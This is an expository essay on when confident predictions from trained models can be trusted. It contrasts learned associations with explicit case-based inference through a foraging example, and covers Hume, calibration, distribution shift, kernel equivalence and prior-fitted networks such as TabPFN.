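# When to trust confident predictions that come from learned associations rather than explicit inference

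## What does it mean to predict from learned associations instead of reasoning from cases?

Every prediction from experience draws on past cases, each consisting of an input and the outcome that followed it. A predictor can use explicit inference, stating its evidence and each step of its reasoning so that anyone can inspect them. It can also rely on a learned association, which is a tendency, acquired through training on cases, to give a certain output for a certain input. A person who recognises a friend's voice on the telephone relies on a learned association, and so does an email program that filters spam. Philosophers have argued over such predictions since at least the eighteenth century, and psychologists have long studied them in people and animals. Most machine learning models now predict this way, without consulting the examples that trained them.

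### One mushroom, three procedures

Suppose a forager keeps a notebook with 100 entries, one for each mushroom she has met. An entry lists cap colour, gill colour, whether the stem has a ring, smell and height, and ends with a label, edible or poisonous. Today she finds a mushroom with a brown cap, white gills, a ringed stem and a mild smell, nine centimetres tall. (The figures are imaginary, and no one should eat anything on the strength of them.)

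She can count the entries that share the new mushroom's cap, gills, ring and smell. There are twelve, and nine of them were edible. If the new one is like them, the chance that it is edible is about 9/12, or 75%. But this estimate depends on which features she chooses to match. If she had also required the same height, perhaps only two entries would have remained, too few for the proportion to mean much.

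She can also look for the most similar entry and copy its label. She needs a way to measure similarity, for example by giving a point for each shared feature and subtracting a small penalty for each centimetre of difference in height. Entry 41 scores highest and is labelled edible, so she answers edible. Computer scientists call such methods instance-based because they store the training cases and put off the computation until a new input arrives. The standard version, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k most similar cases and predicts the most common label among them. In case-based reasoning, a closely related method, a program retrieves an old problem, adapts its solution to the new one and stores the result as another case.

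She can instead apply weights, one number for each feature. Last winter she adjusted them to match the notebook's labels as closely as possible, then burned the notebook. The sum starts at 0.4. A brown cap adds 1.1, white gills subtract 1.6, a ring subtracts 0.3, a mild smell adds 1.5, and height has no effect. The total is 1.1, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), converts to a probability of 0.75.

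### Four properties that come apart

All three procedures favour "edible", and two of them give the same 75%. They differ in what the answer is based on, and people who contrast "reasoning" with "pattern matching" tend to conflate four properties.

| Procedure | Keeps the cases? | States its steps? | Can report its evidence? | Can revise when a case proves false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting matches | Yes | Yes | Yes: twelve entries, nine edible | Yes, by recounting |
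| Copying the nearest entry | Yes | No | In part: one entry | Yes, by correcting the entry |
| Applying fitted weights | No | No | No | Only by further training |

Copying the nearest entry doesn't fit the usual contrast between learned associations and reasoning from cases, because the procedure keeps every case but doesn't deliberate. It computes a distance and copies a label, without weighing entry 41 against the eleven other close matches, three of which were poisonous. A weight such as "white gills, minus 1.6" doesn't show the evidence behind it, even though one could call the visible arithmetic a set of stated steps. Nobody could recover from that weight how many white-gilled mushrooms the forager had met, or what happened to the people who ate them.

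Other mixtures are possible. A forager who follows a printed rule, such as "don't eat mushrooms with white gills and a ring," can state the rule behind her prediction even though she has no cases. Another forager, who discards her notebook of cases but keeps a tally for each combination of features, can still report that nine of twelve specimens were edible, and she can correct the tally if she learns that one of the nine was poisonous. The tally also preserves the weight of evidence, meaning the amount of relevant data behind a probability. A probability of 75% alone doesn't show whether it came from nine out of twelve specimens or 900 out of 1,200.

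Different procedures can give the same answers, so the answers alone are not enough to identify the procedure. In *Similarity and rules*, the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) compared a rule requiring at least two of three features (long legs, an angular body, spots), a comparison with a typical specimen, and a small neural network, and showed that all three can sort items identically. On their account, a system uses a rule when it strictly matches a new item to something stored that is more abstract than the item, and uses similarity when it partially matches the item to something stored that is equally specific. Standard neural networks do neither, because they store no past inputs and never compare the input with their weights; activation just flows through the network. Similar inputs do tend to give similar outputs, but that doesn't mean the network computes similarity, just as water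 doesn't compute similarity when similar rocks make similar splashes. Hahn and Chater argue that the procedures differ in how they learn, how they behave under noise and how easily one can modify them.

How easily a method can be modified matters when a recorded case turns out to be wrong. Suppose the person who ate mushroom 41 fell ill two days later and nobody updated the label. Once the forager corrects it, the count drops to eight out of twelve, or 67%, and copying predicts "poisonous" instead. The weights still give 0.75, and she cannot remove entry 41's contribution using only the weights, because fitting blended it with the other 99. To correct them, she needs a surviving copy of the notebook or new cases.

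Philosophers have traditionally held that associations in the mind are similarly hard to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two things can change them: extinction, in which the cue keeps appearing without what it usually accompanies, and counterconditioning, in which it appears with something of the opposite value. Reasons cannot. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the cause was poison poured over the fish. The claim that reasons have no effect is partly true by definition, since the entry defines associative structures as alterable only in these two ways. And some attitudes that psychologists had classed as associative turn out to respond to reasons. In experiments that the entry describes, people read about a man who broke into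 a building and seemed to ransack it. When they then learned that he had gone in to save people from a fire, their implicit attitude to him changed at once. So one has to test whether reasons can correct a fast, wordless judgement, rather than assume that they can't.

### Hume on custom

A model with fitted weights can predict without going back to the cases it learned from. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought people ordinarily form expectations in a similar way. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, he imagined a person with excellent powers of reasoning who arrives suddenly in the world. At first this person sees one event follow another and can infer nothing. After meeting flame and heat together many times, he expects heat when he sees flame, and he would go on expecting it even if someone convinced him that no argument supported the step. Hume attributed this to custom, or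 habit, a propensity that repetition produces without any reasoning.

Hume's main argument is that we draw an inference from a thousand instances that we could not draw from one, even though the one is no different from the rest. He held that reason does not work this way, since reasoning about one circle leads to the same conclusion as reasoning about all the circles in the universe. So the repetition must add something other than an argument.

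A statistician will rightly object that, although proofs about circles need only one circle, reasoning about proportions depends on the number of cases. Nine out of twelve leaves far more room for error than 900 out of 1,200. But the calculation assumes that the new mushroom comes from the same source as the recorded ones, and nothing in the notebook establishes that. The forager who counts therefore also takes the kind of step Hume described when she goes from the twelve recorded mushrooms to the thirteenth, though she has the advantage that the step is explicit.

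In the earlier *Treatise*, Hume described a traveller who stops at a river because he foresees that he would sink and suffocate if he went on. The traveller does not recall any drowning he has seen or heard of. His mind moves from the idea of water to that of drowning "without the assistance of the memory". Hume's evidence was that he was never conscious of any operation in between, but introspection is weak support for the claim that none occurs. He accepted that reflection on past experience may assist custom when the conjunction of events is rare or unusual, and that a single careful experiment can be enough, because the experimenter already believes, from habit, that like objects in like circumstances have like effects. Hume's account explains how expectations arise but leaves open whether they are justified. Later philosophers took up that question, including John Pollock, who allowed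 for induction without remembered data.

### From case to case, or through a rule

The statistician Vladimir Vapnik drew a different distinction, between two ways of getting from old cases to new ones. In induction, as *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (Vapnik, 2006) uses the word, one goes from particular cases to a general rule and then applies that rule to a new case. In transduction, one goes directly from particular cases to the new one. The forager's weights come from induction, because she fitted them before she met this mushroom and they amount to a rule for every possible mushroom. Copying entry 41 is transduction, an idea that *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) relates to instance-based and case-based learning. Transduction need not involve explicit inference, since one can copy a label without stating any reasons.

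Vapnik argues for transduction on the grounds that a forager only needs a verdict on the mushroom in hand, which is easier to get right than a rule for all mushrooms. Some results support him. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston (1999) reported in *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* that estimating the wanted values directly can be more accurate than first estimating a function. Vapnik also describes a contest to predict the activity of drug molecules, with 1,909 training cases and 634 test cases. A support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can, reached 74.5% accuracy in its inductive form and 82.3% in its transductive form. The transductive form also used the unlabelled test molecules, which are not available when a rule is fitted in advance.

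Reasoning from cases is not always more accurate. Gammerman and colleagues trained two methods to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using 800 digits for training and 100 for testing. Their transductive method made five errors and left one digit undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made one error. They had designed their method to maximise confidence, which reduced its accuracy, but it also measures the evidence behind each prediction. It needs the training cases to do this. It labels the new digit a 7, fits a boundary to all the data, and counts the support vectors, the few cases that determine the boundary. It then does the same with the label 2. If only 5% of the cases are support vectors when the label is 7, and the new digit is one of them, then either 7 is the wrong label or a one-in-twenty coincidence has occurred. The confidence in "2" is then 95%. If all the cases come independently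 from one continuous distribution, the chance that the method errs while attaching 95% confidence or more is at most 5%.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a predictor attaches to its answer, whether it states that probability, computes it or, in a person, feels it. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses rain forecasts as an example. Let p(x) be the forecast probability of rain on a day with features x, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it issues, so it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

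People can take a calibrated forecast at face value. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one means a loss of 0.9. Then the best policy is to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that threshold to it directly, even if a better forecast is possible.

Calibration is a weak guarantee. If 70% of the mushrooms in a forest are edible, a forager who gives every mushroom a 70% chance of being edible is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which ones to pick. Two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each averages over a different group of days. Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated overall but wrong about patients with a certain medical history,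 who are too few to noticeably affect the average. A stricter standard, multicalibration, also requires calibration within each of many subgroups.

An accurate predictor can also be badly calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes a classifier that always picks the most likely label and assigns it a probability of 1. It is as accurate as any classifier can be, but its calibration can be arbitrarily bad. The forager who copies entry 41 and says she is certain makes the same mistake.

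Calibration is also relative to a set of cases. For a finite data set, *Beyond ECE* (2026) defines it as the observed fraction of correct answers at each level of confidence, assuming no other knowledge. A forager's calibration in one forest doesn't show that the forager will be calibrated in another.

### What makes a setting new

Implicit generalisation means applying a learned association to an input that was not among the training cases, and nearly every use of a trained model involves it. The risk depends on how the input differs from those cases. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training cases and the one that produces the new cases. In its mildest form, the forager meets the same kinds of mushroom in different proportions. Three other forms are more troublesome.

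The new mushroom may combine familiar features in a new way. She has seen red caps and ringed stems, but never both on one mushroom. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls such an input out-of-combination, meaning that the training cases cover each part but not the whole. Counting finds no matches and so gives no proportion, which at least alerts her. Copying returns the label of the closest entry, and the weights return a probability that looks like any other. That probability may be sound if the features contribute separately, but badly wrong if red caps are dangerous only with a ring. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies an extreme version, in which each training case has one active factor, as when researchers test drugs one at a time, and the test cases have several at once. Its method can recover the full set of responses, but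 only if the true relation belongs to a suitable structural class. Familiar parts are therefore necessary but not sufficient for this sort of generalisation. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), a model failed on images made up entirely of small figures that had appeared in its training data, because the pairings were new.

An input may also lie outside the range of the training cases, such as a mushroom 20 centimetres tall when the tallest in the notebook was 14. Definitions of the range vary. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) counts any input outside the convex hull of the training set as extrapolation. The convex hull is roughly the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the cases. By that test, if the notebook has only tall narrow mushrooms and short broad ones, a tall broad mushroom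 can be out of range even though its height and breadth are each familiar.

Netanyahu and colleagues show that one kind of novelty, an input outside the known range, can be turned into the other, a new combination of familiar parts. Their method predicts from a stored case plus the difference between that case and the new input. It treats a 20-centimetre mushroom as a 12-centimetre one plus 8 centimetres, and the notebook contains both a 12-centimetre entry and pairs of entries that differ by 8. The method can handle the new combination if the true relation has a simple enough mathematical form (a product of one factor for the difference and one for the stored case, or a short sum of such products). Because it uses both trained weights and stored cases, the method is another mixture that doesn't fit a two-way contrast between learning and consulting cases.

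The last possibility is that the relation between input and outcome changes. Suppose the forager moves to a country where a poisonous species looks exactly like an edible one at home. Every feature and combination of features is familiar, but the old label is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey, calls this concept shift and reserves "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation intact. Some authors use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, whether or not the relation also changes.

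In *FLUXtrapolation*, Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Their data come from 207 towers that record the exchange of carbon and water between land and air. To measure the change in inputs, they tested how well a classifier could tell training inputs from test inputs. To measure the change in relation, they reweighted the test cases to resemble the training inputs and looked at how much the error still rose. The inputs changed least when the task was to predict later years at known sites, more at new sites, and most at the hottest sites. The relation followed a different pattern. For water loss, it changed markedly in later years at known sites and at the hottest sites, but less at randomly chosen new sites. Fries and colleagues point to drivers that the inputs omit, such as soil and undergrowth,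 so predictions for a site can be wrong even when its inputs closely resemble the training data.

A changed relation is also the hardest of these to notice. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, examining them won't reveal the change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) observes that detecting it requires labelled outcomes, which the forager could get from a laboratory test or by eating the find and becoming ill.

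Now that the notebook is gone, we can ask whether her 75% is warranted and how anyone else could tell. Her confidence comes from a learned association, with no cases left to consult and no stated steps leading to the answer. Under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to yield true beliefs, it can still be warranted. Other views require reasons that she can no longer give. A companion deciding whether to share the meal has only her number and her record on earlier mushrooms, and must judge whether this mushroom is new in a way that makes the record irrelevant.

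## How can a trained function do the work of induction after the cases are gone?

Reasoning explicitly from past cases requires a record or memory of them, which people seldom have outside science. Someone who recognises cats at a glance has seen a great many cats but remembers few of those occasions. The philosophers Pollock and Oved propose in *Vision, Knowledge, And The Mystery Link* that the mind performs induction by summarising cases as they arrive, so most of the induction is done before anyone needs a prediction. Whether such a summary can replace the cases depends on what information it keeps. For simple predictors one can calculate this exactly, and the results carry over imperfectly to large neural networks.

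### Pollock's modules and detectors

Someone using explicit induction to identify a cat would first conclude from remembered cases that things with a certain look, in certain circumstances, tend to be cats. They would then apply this generalisation to the animal crossing the road, a step philosophers call the statistical syllogism. Roughly, they would reason, "This looks such-and-such, and things that look such-and-such are very probably cats, so this is a cat." The inference is defeasible, meaning its conclusion can be reasonable and still be overturned by new information, such as the fact that a neighbour has put out a stuffed cat.

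Pollock and Oved doubt that people usually reason like this. The generalisation would require remembering a huge amount of data. The syllogism would require a belief about how the animal looks, but people often can't say which features they use to recognise a cat or, in the case of professional chicken sexers, to tell the sex of a newborn chick. Pollock and Oved suggest that people instead use "quick and inflexible" (Q&I) modules, which are special-purpose mental processes that produce an output without deliberation. Some of these modules summarise data, and experience also trains what they call detectors. A cat-detector takes in the visual image and beliefs about the context, and directly produces the judgement "cat". People acquire their detectors from the cats they meet, so someone who has never seen a Manx, which has no tail, may fail to recognise one. The judgement also comes in degrees.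 A furry ball across the room may only tentatively seem to be a cat, a closer look makes the judgement firmer, and purring may settle it.

Much of this, like Hume's account of custom, rests on introspection. But Pollock and Oved also hold that a detector should work logically like an explicit appeal to induction and the statistical syllogism, only faster and without the intermediate beliefs. They don't show that human detectors meet this standard. It is still useful, because we can ask whether any trained function gives the same answer, with the same degree of support, as explicit induction from the same cases would have given.

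In *Rational Agents*, Pollock's examples of Q&I modules include whatever lets people catch a baseball. Modules are faster, but explicit reasoning is more flexible, so he thought reasoning should handle the cases that no module covers, monitor the modules, and override them when necessary. A fielder can catch a fly ball without calculating anything, but he needs to think if he notices that the ball will hit an overhead wire first.

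People can't check every inference by explicit reasoning, though. Pollock argues in *Rational Cognition* that if they had to consult an explicit rule before each inference, they would first need a justified belief about how the rule applied, which would require another rule, and so on without end. Reasoning must therefore rely on procedures that people follow automatically, much as they ride a bicycle. So explicit inference also depends on unstated dispositions, but unlike a detector, it exposes its steps. To override a detector sensibly, a reasoner also needs some idea of how much experience the detector's verdict is based on, which the verdict alone doesn't provide.

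### Running summaries and the weight of evidence

Suppose the forager keeps only a tally of edible and poisonous specimens for one kind of mushroom, and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every proportion of edible mushrooms from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s edible specimens out of n, Bayes's theorem gives an expected proportion of m = (s + 1)/(n + 2). The standard deviation, which measures how far the true proportion might plausibly lie from m, is √(m(1 − m)/(n + 3)).

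| Tally | Expected proportion | Standard deviation | Expected proportion after three more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If each specimen has the same unknown chance of being edible, independently of the others, then the two numbers in the tally keep everything from a thousand notebook entries that helps predict whether the next specimen is edible. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, and these conditions are the most favourable for Pollock's idea of summarising data as it comes in.

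A simple learned association stores only a strength. If the forager remembers "about 0.9", she can't tell whether it came from ten specimens or a thousand, so she has lost the weight of evidence. Suppose that after each specimen she moves the strength a tenth of the way towards the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. From 0.9, a failure takes her to 0.81 in either case. A running average would fall to 0.82 after ten specimens and only to 0.899 after a thousand, but she can't compute that without knowing how many specimens she has seen.

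This loss is harmless for a single bet on the next mushroom if the probability is right, because the expected gain depends only on the probability. It matters when she decides whether to gather more cases, how much to revise her estimate after a surprise, or how to combine it with another forager's. Storing a cautious 0.83 for the short record, to allow for the small sample, doesn't solve the problem, because 833 edible specimens out of 1,000 would also give 0.83.

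The same problem arises in machine learning when a network has to summarise a set of observations. In a common design, the network converts each observation into a list of numbers and averages the lists. Wehenkel, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) note in *It Just Takes Two* that such a network, if trained on sets of one size, does not generalise to other sizes, and that the standard remedy is to vary the size in training and supply it as an extra input.

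An average can be a complete summary if the size of the set is included. For measurements of two quantities that follow a joint bell curve, five averages are enough: those of each quantity, each square and the product. In that setting, Wehenkel and colleagues' method closely tracked the exact answer for sets of up to 100,000 observations, although they had used sets of only one or two to train the part that converts observations. But they also prove that averaging is complete only for the exponential family, a broad class of statistical models. It doesn't suit estimating the upper limit of a range, for example, because the largest observation matters most and an average obscures it.

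### One predictor written two ways

Tallies suit yes-or-no outcomes, but many learned predictors compute a number from weights. The simplest example has a single weight, w, and predicts y = wx. Suppose it has two training cases, one with input 1 and outcome 1 and the other with input 2 and outcome 2. Ridge regression chooses the weight that makes the squared errors small, plus a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of 1, it minimises

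(1 − w)² + (2 − 2w)² + w².

The solution is w = (1×1 + 2×2)/(1² + 2² + 1) = 5/6. At x = 3, the prediction is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. (Without the penalty it would be 3.)

One can get the same number without the weight, by going back to the cases. Multiply the new input by each old input, as a crude measure of similarity, then multiply each product by a coefficient for that case and add:

1/6 × (1×3) + 1/3 × (2×3) = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

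The coefficients are the errors that the fitted line leaves on the two cases, since 1 − 5/6 = 1/6 and 2 − 10/6 = 1/3. (With a penalty other than 1, each coefficient would be the error divided by the penalty.) A function that measures similarity in this way is a kernel, and a predictor that adds up weighted similarities to stored cases is a kernel machine. The weight is a weighted sum of the cases, because 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 5/6. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves that the two forms give the same predictions throughout training if both start from zero and learn by gradient descent.

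As with Hahn and Chater's three procedures, the predictions alone don't show whether this predictor "uses cases". The two forms differ only in what they store and in what a person can do with it. Someone with the sum can see that the case at input 2 contributes 2 of the 2.5, but someone with only the weight can't even tell how many cases there were, since a single case with input 1 and outcome 5/3 also gives a weight of 5/6.

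However, deleting a false case's term from the sum does not correct the prediction. Suppose the case at input 2 turns out to be false. Deleting its term leaves 0.5, but refitting on the remaining case gives a weight of 1/2 and a prediction of 1.5. The results differ because the remaining case's coefficient of 1/6 was right only while the other case was included. Keeping the cases makes revision possible, but it still requires redoing the inference.

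### How far the equivalence extends to deep networks

Domingos (2020) claims in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that something similar holds for almost any trained model. The argument starts from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. In the two-case example, without the penalty and starting from w = 0, the errors are 1 and 2. A step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5 to the weight. This raises the prediction at x = 3 by 1.5, of which 0.3 comes from the case at input 1 and 1.2 from the case at input 2. The change from every later step can be divided between the cases in the same way. Once training ends, the prediction equals the starting prediction plus the total contribution of each case.

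This bookkeeping doesn't depend on the model being a straight line. In a deep network, the contribution of a case at any moment is its error multiplied by a similarity score, the tangent kernel. The score measures how far a change of weights that moves the output for the training case would also move the output for the new input. For very small steps and squared error, the final prediction for an input x is

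f(x) = f₀(x) + ∫ Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₜ(xᵢ)) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network, fₜ is the network at time t in training, Kₜ is the tangent kernel at that time, and the sum runs over the training cases (xᵢ, yᵢ). Domingos rearranges this into the form of a kernel machine, with a "path kernel" that adds up the similarity over the whole of training. On his reading, the weights of a deep network are a superposition of its training examples, and the result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data.

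The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't support all of that. An ordinary kernel machine fixes its coefficients before any new input arrives. In Domingos's version the coefficients depend on the new input, as he acknowledges in a remark after the proof. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to stop the derivation at the integral. On their account, only the rate at which the prediction changes during training is exactly a kernel machine. The kernel's measure of similarity also changes during training, because it depends on the weights, which the cases have shaped. A network can therefore still learn which inputs to treat as alike, which is a large part of what people mean by learning a representation.

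The step size is less of a problem. Real training takes finite steps, and Courtois and colleagues show that the resulting error grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact formula for finite networks trained in finite steps, but the formula reduces to a single kernel machine only under an extra condition on the loss function. Otherwise, it combines kernels from the successive steps. According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), the basic result also holds when the learning rate changes over time.

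A more basic objection is that nobody can evaluate the formula from the trained network alone. The formula requires every training case and the weights at every moment of training, and the finished network contains neither. It therefore gives a causal history of the prediction. It shows how much each case contributed to the answer, but it doesn't describe an operation the network carries out when a new input arrives. Hahn and Chater's point that a network which stores no past inputs cannot be comparing anything with them still stands.

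*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) gives a better description of what the finished network does. The philosopher Nicholas Shea calls a computational step content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. A network that labels pictures maps one region of inputs to "train" and another to "cherry", and the mapping that works for trains is little help with cherries. The network's memory of its training is implicit in these mappings. A non-content-specific step applies the same procedure to every input. Some game-playing systems store each situation they meet, along with the reward that followed. In a new situation, they retrieve the most similar entries and average their rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. The same calculation works for any situation because the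 facts about particular situations are in the stored entries.

A content-specific network needs a lot of training, and further training can destroy what it has already learned, but it answers quickly. A system with a store can learn from a single episode, but its searches take longer as the store grows. So a weighted sum over cases and a trained network can give identical answers but differ in how they learn from the next case.

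### Doing the inference in advance

A network can also learn how to draw conclusions from cases by training on many tasks other than the one at hand. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation used in one long period of training is spread over all the quick predictions that follow. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced one version, the prior-data fitted network.

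To train such a network, researchers write a program that draws an artificial task at random, generates a small data set from it and hides one of the outcomes. The network receives the rest of the data set, including the input whose outcome is hidden, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. The program then scores the network by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to another task.

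The forager's tally shows why this procedure leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose that each simulated task is a new kind of mushroom, whose proportion of edible specimens the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The network receives ten outcomes and has to predict an eleventh. Among all the simulated tasks in which nine of the ten were edible, the eleventh is edible 10/12 of the time, or 83%, just as Bayes's theorem implies. If the network always answers q after nine out of ten, its average log loss on those tasks is

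−0.83 log q − 0.17 log(1 − q).

The average loss is smallest when the network's answer, q, is also 0.83. An answer of 0.90, the raw proportion, gives an average loss of 0.472, while 0.83 gives 0.451. Training therefore pushes the network towards 0.83, although nobody has programmed Bayes's theorem into it.

The general proof has the same structure. Let D be the data set the network receives, x the new input and y the missing outcome. Among simulated examples that share the same D and x, the outcomes occur with frequencies p(y | x, D). This is by definition the Bayesian prediction if one's prior beliefs match the program that generates the tasks. If the network outputs q(y | x, D), its average loss on these examples is the entropy of p, which the network can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A network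 that minimises the total loss and is flexible enough to represent the Bayesian prediction must therefore give that prediction for every data set the program can produce.

Actual networks only approximate this optimum, but some come very close. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, a family of models for smooth functions, where the exact Bayesian predictions are known. The network's averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. On a harder version with no exact solution, the network came closer to the true prediction than two standard approximations did, and ran at least 200 times faster. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer trained similarly on a different statistical problem also came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate wherever the researchers could compute it.

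### Only for tasks like those in training

The proof covers only the tasks that the program generates. Suppose the program had drawn the proportion of edible mushrooms from between 0.4 and 0.6. After nine edible specimens out of ten, an ideally trained network would answer 0.54, and after 900 out of 1,000 it would answer 0.60. Both answers are correct for the simulated world but far too low for a wood where 90% of the mushrooms are edible, and no amount of data would raise the answer above 0.6. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves more generally that, under suitable conditions, as data accumulate, the exact Bayesian prediction settles on the possibility within the prior that is closest to the truth.

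The size of a data set can also fall outside the range used in training. The best-known prior-fitted network, TabPFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. Its original version trained on simulated tables of up to about 1,000 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler points out that the Bayesian argument can't explain this, because nothing forces the network to approximate Bayesian inference on table sizes outside its training range. He treats such networks as "pre-tuned, but untrained predictors" and asks what makes a fixed procedure improve with more data. The procedure's random error vanishes if the influence of any single case shrinks fast enough as the table grows, but its systematic error vanishes only if it concentrates on cases close to the new input, which TabPFN's transformer design does not guarantee.

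TabPFN learns from artificial tables, which a program generates from random networks of cause and effect. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts their number at about 130 million. Later versions handle larger real tables, with up to 50,000 rows for Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and a million for its *TabPFN-3.5*, released in September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* ranks first on TabArena, a standard benchmark for this kind of prediction, and first overall on BeyondArena, which includes harder tests such as predicting for new groups (a hospital absent from the training rows, for example) or for later dates. But on BeyondArena's full sets of new groups, later dates and large tables, ordinary neural networks that engineers had tuned for each data set still did best.

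Earlier versions had done worse on those tests, and Prior Labs responded partly by adding more grouped data to the artificial tables. The company also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes the table, so the improvement can't all be due to the new tables. Other results suggest more directly that the simulated tasks matter. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the main releases up to TabPFN-3 trained only on artificial tables, while a variant called Real-TabPFN continued its training on real ones. In Prior Labs' tests, real data improved TabPFN-2.5 as well, which suggests that the artificial tables were missing something. *Survival In-Context* (2026) extends the method to predicting the time until an event such as death, using data in which many records end before the event happens. This required a new program to simulate such records,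 and the paper calls the prior "the central modeling assumption".

An explicit method also depends on its assumptions. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes, which keep the cases and predict from them by a stated formula. The Gaussian process's assumptions happened to suit the Griewank function, a standard test function. With ten inputs and 100 training points, its typical error there was 1.1% of the spread in the outcomes, compared with 51% for TabPFN. TabPFN did better on the Rosenbrock function with ten inputs and 400 training points, where its error was 10.5%, compared with 34% for the Gaussian process.

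TabPFN did badly on the Griewank function but was not overconfident. Its 95% intervals averaged more than twice the standard deviation of the outcomes, and they received only a small penalty for outcomes that fell outside them. On a buckling problem with four inputs and 40 points, the Gaussian process had a smaller error than TabPFN but was overconfident. Its intervals were so narrow that they received a large penalty for the outcomes they missed. The network can thus estimate its own uncertainty better than a method that keeps the cases and uses an explicit formula.

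### Cases in the weights and cases in the input

TabPFN still uses cases when it makes a prediction. The millions of artificial tables it was trained on are gone, absorbed into the weights, but the real table is part of the input every time. For example, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN-3 and 3.5 to a new subject by supplying that subject's training data as context, without changing any weights. If the forager still had her notebook, she could enter all 100 mushrooms into TabPFN together with the new one and get a probability at once.

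In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) sort learning methods by where they put the data for the current task. Ordinary training turns the data into weights. Some methods compress it into a short internal code, while prior-fitted networks leave it in the input, as do language models given worked examples in a prompt. Mittal and colleagues note that when the data stays in the input, it is hard to tell which part of the network's activity represents the data set and which part makes the prediction. So even when the cases are present, we still can't inspect the steps from them to the answer.

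Such networks also blur Shea's distinction. He treats a language model's use of examples in its prompt as a disposition to respond to one long input, and so as closer to the content-specific style. But a prior-fitted network has learned to handle millions of unrelated tables by approximating a general procedure for drawing conclusions from data. Shea allows that a network can learn a non-content-specific computation. If so, training can store a way of using evidence in the weights, as well as a set of answers.

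Engineers can move cases from the input into the weights. Prior Labs offers a tool that converts TabPFN-2.5 into a small neural network or a set of decision trees for one table. The converted model is much faster and keeps most of the accuracy, but it predicts without the table, as the forager does without her notebook.

### What compression loses

The ridge example shows what such a conversion loses, starting with the amount of data. The two original cases and the single case with outcome 5/3 both give a weight of 5/6. On a Bayesian reading of the same calculation (with a variance of 1 for the noise and for the prior on the weight), the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 3 is 1.2 with two cases and 2.1 with one. To recover this difference, the predictor must also keep the sum of the squared inputs.

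That number also helps to show where the data lay. At x = 30, far outside the training cases, the weight alone gives 25 with no indication that the prediction is less reliable, while the second number raises the standard deviation from 1.2 to 12. But it records the positions of the cases only crudely. A single case whose input and outcome are both √5, or about 2.24, would leave exactly the same totals as the cases at 1 and 2. This makes no difference if the true relation is a straight line through zero, but if the relation curves, it matters a great deal whether anyone observed a case near 1. A summary is complete only relative to a model, so someone who comes to doubt the model will need the original cases.

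Compression also makes it impossible to withdraw a case, such as entry 41 in the burned notebook, unless the predictor keeps the right totals. Suppose again that the case at input 2 is false. A forager who kept the totals and remembers the case can subtract its contribution and get the correct weight of 1/2. If she kept only the weight of 5/6, remembering the case isn't enough, because the correction also depends on how much other data there was. Deep networks keep no such totals, and each case's effect depends on the weights at that point in training and changes the effects of later cases. The reliable way to remove a case from a deep network is to train it again without that case.

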